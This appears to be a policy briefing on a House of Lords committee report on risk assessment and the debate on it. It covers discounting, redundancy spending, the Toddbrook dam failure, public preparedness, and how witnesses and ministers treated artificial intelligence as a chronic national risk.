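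### Discounting and the case for prevention

The Treasury's Green Book sets out how officials should compare the costs and benefits of a policy. Later costs and benefits count for less, partly because people generally prefer good things sooner. The present value of a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, at a discount rate *r*, is *B* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ. The standard rate at the time of the inquiry was 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, £100 million of damage avoided in 30 years' time counts as about £36 million today.

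The committee concluded that discounting favoured short-term gains and discouraged spending against risk. Discounting does lower the value of prevention, but not always by enough to make it not worth the cost. For example, if a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year and a wall would prevent £100 million of damage, the wall would save an average of £1 million a year. Over 30 years, that is £30 million before discounting and about £18 million after, so a wall costing £10 million would still be worth building.

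Letwin objected to the method as well as the rate. He said it was unsuited to "insurance risk", meaning rare events with very large consequences. In an average, a 1% chance of losing £10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of £100 million. But people who insure their houses knowingly pay more than their average loss to avoid one that would ruin them. A government can absorb larger losses than a household, but a disaster that damaged most of the economy at once would strain it too.

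Politics and yearly budgets are probably a greater obstacle than the arithmetic. Dame Margaret Beckett, a former Cabinet minister, said that in her experience the hardest thing was getting the Treasury to look beyond this year's Budget or the next. Sir David Spiegelhalter and Dr Alexandra Freeman, Cambridge specialists in explaining risk to the public, pointed out that any one disaster is unlikely to strike during a particular government's term. Ministers who prepare for it will therefore probably see no return, and voters may think the money was wasted.

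The committee cited research that estimated the benefits of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost on average. That supports spending more on prevention in general, but it is weaker evidence for spending on solar storms or other disasters with little history, because nobody can estimate the benefit with much confidence.

### Paying for spare capacity

Viscount Thurso told the House that "resilience automatically implies redundancy". A resilient system needs spare capacity, such as extra stocks, back-up generators or a second supplier, and the country may never use some of it. In a year without a disaster, this looks like waste. He cited carmakers that could not maintain production because their computer chips came from a few countries in difficulty. He wanted the Treasury to treat spending on spare capacity as an investment and leave its "cash-book comfort zone".

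The committee proposed a flexible spending target for resilience, based on the capabilities that the new office judged necessary. Without the office, nobody could make that judgement independently. Neville-Rolfe said that departments were responsible for investing against their own risks and that some areas had dedicated funds. The government had promised local resilience forums £7.5 million a year for three years, or about £200,000 a year for each of the 38 in England. Lord Arbuthnot wanted the Treasury to change its approach, so he found it "ominous" that the framework described it as continuing to seek the best value for money.

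An MP told the June 2026 debate that Britain was aiming to meet the "resilience component" of its NATO spending commitment, which is 1.5% of national income. This target differs from the committee's idea because NATO members agreed a common percentage rather than working it out from the gaps in British preparations.

Insurers could bear some of the cost. The committee wanted the government to explore sharing risks too large for private companies to cover, since the state often ends up paying for them anyway. The Treasury was willing to consider such schemes if insurers carried a fair share of the risk, taxpayers were paid for any guarantee, and the guarantee was limited.

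### Toddbrook and the register of ageing infrastructure

On 1 August 2019, after days of heavy rain, part of the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam, collapsed at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire. About 1,500 people had to leave Whaley Bridge for several days while engineers lowered the water. Professor David Balmforth, who led an independent review, told the committee that the spillway should have withstood a one-in-10,000-year flood. It failed in a flood slightly smaller than a one-in-100-year event. Balmforth blamed poor design and incomplete maintenance, though the reservoir had complied with the law.

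Local planners had a map showing where the water would go and whom to evacuate, but only because the Derbyshire forum had spent some surplus money on one. No law required a map. The recommendation on reservoir plans in the table above comes from this case.

Lord Mair used Toddbrook to argue for a "depreciation register", a regularly updated list of the condition of critical national infrastructure. Dr Tim Stone, chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, had asked the committee for a two-page annual summary of how much useful life the most important assets had left. "Without visibility of measurement, you will not get management," he said. Lord Mair also cited fatal bridge collapses in Minneapolis in 2007 and Genoa in 2018. Neither bridge had sensors to warn of deterioration, and he thought sensor data would almost certainly have prevented both disasters.

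A register of assets' ages and repairs would help the Treasury anticipate large repair bills, but it would not necessarily have prevented the damage at Toddbrook. A poorly designed structure can be dangerous from the day it opens, and an engineer has to inspect it to find the fault. Chris Train, a former head of the gas network company Cadent, warned that checking assets one by one can miss weaknesses in the system they form.

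Neville-Rolfe would not commit to a register but said she would keep the idea under review. She said departments were expected to monitor ageing infrastructure themselves. Lord Arbuthnot replied that without a register the government would not know when it needed to spend. By June 2026, according to Wood, officials had finished an interactive map of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. He did not say whether the map recorded the age or remaining life of each asset. Ministers had given no date for a companion exercise that would show which resilience standards apply to each sector.

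### The public's part

Sweden sends households a brochure called *If Crisis or War Comes*. It prompts readers to consider how they would manage if normal services stopped, and includes a checklist of supplies and advice on warning signals and false information. A Swedish official told the committee that people liked it and remembered its contents. The committee found little evidence that such information causes panic, and wanted a British version every two years. It also recognised that some households have fewer means to prepare than others.

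Lord Arbuthnot said the government should not treat the British people "like mushrooms". Closing the debate, he quoted Elisabeth Braw, a security analyst who had given evidence to the committee. She had written that the framework barely mentioned the public, and called this an enormous missed opportunity. Lord Harris also found the framework weak on communities. The Bishop of Leicester wanted the law on civil emergencies to recognise faith groups, and recalled that Sikh and Muslim volunteers had served thousands of hot meals after floods in northern England. Neville-Rolfe replied that faith groups already took part in local resilience forums.

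In March 2023 the government launched a system for sending emergency alerts to mobile phones, and it now also runs a website called Prepare. In the July 2026 debate Lord Harris contrasted the website with the booklets that Sweden and most other European countries send to every household. Baroness Wheatcroft asked how many people had visited the website, or even knew it existed.

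## What did the report and the debate say about artificial intelligence?

The committee gave one of its 29 evidence sessions to technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI), but its report barely discusses the dangers of AI that the witnesses described. Three of the fifteen speakers in the debate mentioned AI. One of them, the minister, called it a chronic risk. The government analyses chronic risks separately from the floods, attacks and accidents that it scores in the National Risk Register.

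### The dangers the witnesses described

Four witnesses appeared before the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 13 January 2021. Dr Simon Beard came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Dr Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge. Caroline Gorski ran R2 Data Labs at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill was innovation editor of the Financial Times.

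Cave mainly argued that AI is a general technology, like steam or electricity, rather than a single danger. He imagined a committee studying the risks of the steam engine 200 years ago. It might have worried about exploding engines and hands caught in the gears, and missed industrial warfare, the rapid growth of cities and the rise of communism and fascism. Cave thought the government's risk assessment was making the same kind of mistake by picking out two digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation. He was speaking a week after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. He said online disinformation had fuelled the crowd's anger, and asked what might happen if driverless lorries also put a few million drivers out of work.

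He also warned that using AI to automate hospitals, the energy grid and other critical systems could make them more complex and harder to oversee. This could worsen the spreading failures that worried the committee, because operators who do not understand a system will find it harder to stop a fault in time.

Thornhill was most concerned about cyberattacks, because they can disable so many other services. He also described swarms of drones that use facial recognition to attack people in cities. He had tried GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, and expected such systems to multiply disinformation because their text was so plausible.

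Lord Rees asked whether AI would make cyberattacks worse. Beard replied that attackers and defenders had been in an arms race for 30 or 40 years and that AI was already part of it. Beard added that people are often the weakest point in cybersecurity, and that AI was getting better at deceiving them and finding out things they thought were private. Beard did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

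Another concern was that the public understood AI poorly. Cave's centre and the BBC had asked about 1,000 people how they would describe AI to a friend. About 40% gave a fairly accurate answer, 25% mentioned robots or something similar, and 12% gave an emotional response such as "scary robots". Cave said that people who trust AI too much are easier to manipulate, while people who fear it may refuse useful tools. Beard added that experts did not fully understand the subject either, and compared teaching the public about AI to teaching quantum mechanics in 1930.

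No member asked about AI that might match or surpass human abilities, or escape human control. Thornhill did say that experts disagreed about whether AI threatened human existence, and he put the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at opposite ends of the range of opinion. Cave said that existing AI was much closer to "big data" than to *The Terminator*. This fairly described most systems in use in 2021, but the committee had set out to consider dangers that had not yet appeared.

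### How Rolls-Royce checked its own AI

Gorski gave the most practical evidence. Rolls-Royce had used AI to monitor aircraft engines since about 1999. When it wanted robots to inspect engine components, it needed to trust their findings at least as much as those of human inspectors. It spent two years developing a set of checks called the Aletheia Framework, which it made freely available in December 2020.

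Under this approach, developers control the data that goes into a system, decide what results to expect, and keep monitoring the results after the system is in use. They look for what Gorski called "algorithmic drift", in which a system that continues to learn begins to behave unexpectedly. She compared the checks to choosing an energy supplier, where a customer can test the saving promised by a new tariff against last year's bills.

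Gorski distinguished trustworthiness from fairness and safety. A trustworthy system behaves as its developers expect, so a system that does harm exactly as its makers intended can be "trustworthy but reliably nefarious". She thought public discussion had concentrated on fairness and neglected safety, which she took to include psychological and political harm as well as physical injury. On that view, AI safety applies to YouTube as much as to Tesla.

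The method suits tasks such as inspecting components, where someone can establish the right answer independently. It would be harder to apply to a system like GPT-3, which can write about almost anything, because nobody could list the expected results in advance. Baroness McGregor-Smith found the framework long and complicated, and Gorski agreed that it would need significant work before the public could use it.

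### What they advised, and what the report used

Lord Mair asked each witness for one recommendation. Gorski wanted more people to join discussions of AI's ethics and risks, and had earlier urged the government to involve safety-critical industries. Beard wanted engineers to treat ethics and safety as part of their ordinary work, and gave the example of Beard's father, who built bridges and never felt the need to call them "non-collapsing bridges". Thornhill suggested national emergency exercises that would include farmers, teachers and parents as well as officials and companies.

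Cave's proposal would have changed the risk assessment most. He said the assessment mixed up causes, such as cyberattacks, with outcomes, such as civil unrest. He wanted the government to choose a few outcomes to avoid and ask every department what might contribute to each. For a collapse of critical infrastructure, for example, officials would consider both cyberattacks and the growing opacity of automated systems. AI could then appear under several outcomes, and no department could treat it as another department's responsibility.

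The House of Lords report lists AI among the fields on which the committee took evidence. It has separate boxes on climate change, space weather, biological security and Covid-19, but none on AI. The committee's preference for general resilience over separate forecasts does not explain this, since it still included boxes on those four subjects.

In a passage on international co-operation, the committee wrote that all four witnesses had "highlighted the value of international efforts" against the risks of AI. This is accurate, but it leaves out that Cave said Britain could do most of what was needed at home, and that Thornhill said the country should act without waiting for a global agreement. At the end of the passage, the committee recommended a worldwide system of disease surveillance, without mentioning AI.

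The committee took up more of the witnesses' general advice. It recommended organising the risk assessment around outcomes, much as Cave had suggested, though it credited the idea to other witnesses. It also wanted officials to learn from safety-critical industries and to make more use of "futures" techniques, which are structured ways of thinking about what may happen. Beard had supported these techniques but warned against hype, saying that even the best forecasters could predict very well only up to about 12 months ahead. Beyond that, Beard said, the best method was to bring together people with different knowledge and to publish how they reached their conclusions.

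The report also describes a gap in the government's arrangements. In June 2021 the Prime Minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy, which would study emerging technologies and inform ministers about them. Sir Patrick Vallance, who was to lead it, told the committee about this work, but at the time the government had no plans for the office to inform the National Security Risk Assessment, which listed the gravest dangers to the country.

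### AI in the debate

AI came up only five times in the two-hour debate, in the speeches of Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Mair and Baroness Neville-Rolfe. Nobody mentioned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released six weeks earlier.

According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, Lord Clement-Jones had joined the committee hoping it would address extreme and existential risks, especially those from new technologies such as AI. He named artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, alongside climate change as a "generational" risk. He said the country's assessment and planning for such risks were inadequate, and blamed the habit of looking only two years ahead. His criticism was reasonable, but the committee itself had not asked its AI witnesses about AGI. No other speaker took up his point.

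Lord Clement-Jones also gave a more immediate example of technological risk. BT was replacing copper telephone lines with fibre, apparently without any assessment of the effect on national resilience. A simple telephone on a copper line can work during a power cut because the line carries its own current, while a fibre connection needs electricity in the home. He compared this with a scenario from a book by Sir Oliver Letwin, in which the internet and the electricity supply fail together with no older system to fall back on.

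Lord Rees spoke of "newly emergent mega-threats", including engineered viruses, massive cyberattacks, cascading failures of infrastructure and accidental nuclear war. He thought their likelihood and impact were rising every year. He did not mention AI, although he had earlier asked about its use in cyberattacks.

Lord Mair discussed AI only as a tool that, combined with fibre-optic and wireless sensors and with images from drones and satellites, could help engineers monitor ageing dams, bridges, pipelines and nuclear power stations. Baroness Neville-Rolfe likewise said that data was helping the government work out how AI could flag areas of vulnerability. Neither discussed how anyone would check the results. An AI system that missed a crack in a dam could leave engineers overconfident, which is the problem Rolls-Royce had tried to solve for its robot inspectors.

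### What it means to call AI a chronic risk

Baroness Neville-Rolfe classed AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change. Chronic risks are continuing dangers that build or persist over years, while acute risks are sudden events that call for an emergency response. She said that chronic risks pose continuous challenges to communities, the economy and security, and need a different type of response from acute risks such as flooding or terrorism.

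The label affects how officials assess the danger. They cannot easily give AI as a whole a scenario and a likelihood score, as they do for a flood, because AI is already in use and does not happen at a single moment.

Cave gave evidence two years before the minister used the label, but his argument supports it. He told the committee that putting a technology like AI on the same chart as flooding was "the wrong approach", because its effects run through so many other risks. The scoring system can also obscure these effects. Each likelihood band on the 2026 register spans a fivefold range, so doubling a risk's likelihood moves it up by less than half a band. If AI made ten kinds of attack twice as likely, for example, many of them would stay where they were on the matrix, even though the country should expect twice as many of these attacks. A separate analysis of AI could show the combined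 change.

However, some of the dangers the witnesses described would be sudden. An attack by a swarm of drones, for example, would need an emergency response within minutes or hours. The committee also expected chronic risks to build slowly, which may not hold for AI because it can improve quickly and unpredictably.

A chronic risk is also easier to postpone. Beard told the committee that technological risks would take years to reach their full extent but that the government needed to act on them immediately. In the debate, Viscount Thurso made a similar point about climate change, which he thought was already slipping down the agenda a year after Britain had hosted the COP26 summit. He thought this was because an enemy at the gate can distract from one on the horizon. AI could lose attention in the same way if ministers took "chronic" to mean "not yet urgent".

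These objections are strongest if the government labels AI only as a chronic risk. It can treat the spread of AI as chronic and still plan for particular attacks and breakdowns as acute risks, if officials revise the scores for those acute risks as the technology changes.

### AI in the national risk documents since 2020

The government has broadly taken this double approach. When Cave gave evidence a few weeks after the 2020 register was published, he found that the official assessment covered cyberattacks and disinformation but not AI's wider effects. The 2023 register listed AI as a chronic risk and stated that advances in AI could also affect acute risks, for example by increasing harmful disinformation. The government still analyses chronic and acute risks separately.

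Cyberattacks are still acute risks, whether or not the attackers use AI. Their scores cover only two years, so assessing how much more dangerous AI might make them over a decade depends on the separate analysis.

The government also divides responsibility for AI risks among departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created less than a month after the debate, leads on AI policy, but each department still plans for emergencies in its own field, including any that AI causes or makes worse. If an AI failure cut off electricity, it would involve the energy and technology departments, and perhaps the health department soon afterwards.

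Cave had warned that assigning each risk to one department could encourage departments to work in isolation. He wanted those with digital expertise to advise all the others, and thought the Cabinet Office could co-ordinate this without stronger oversight powers.
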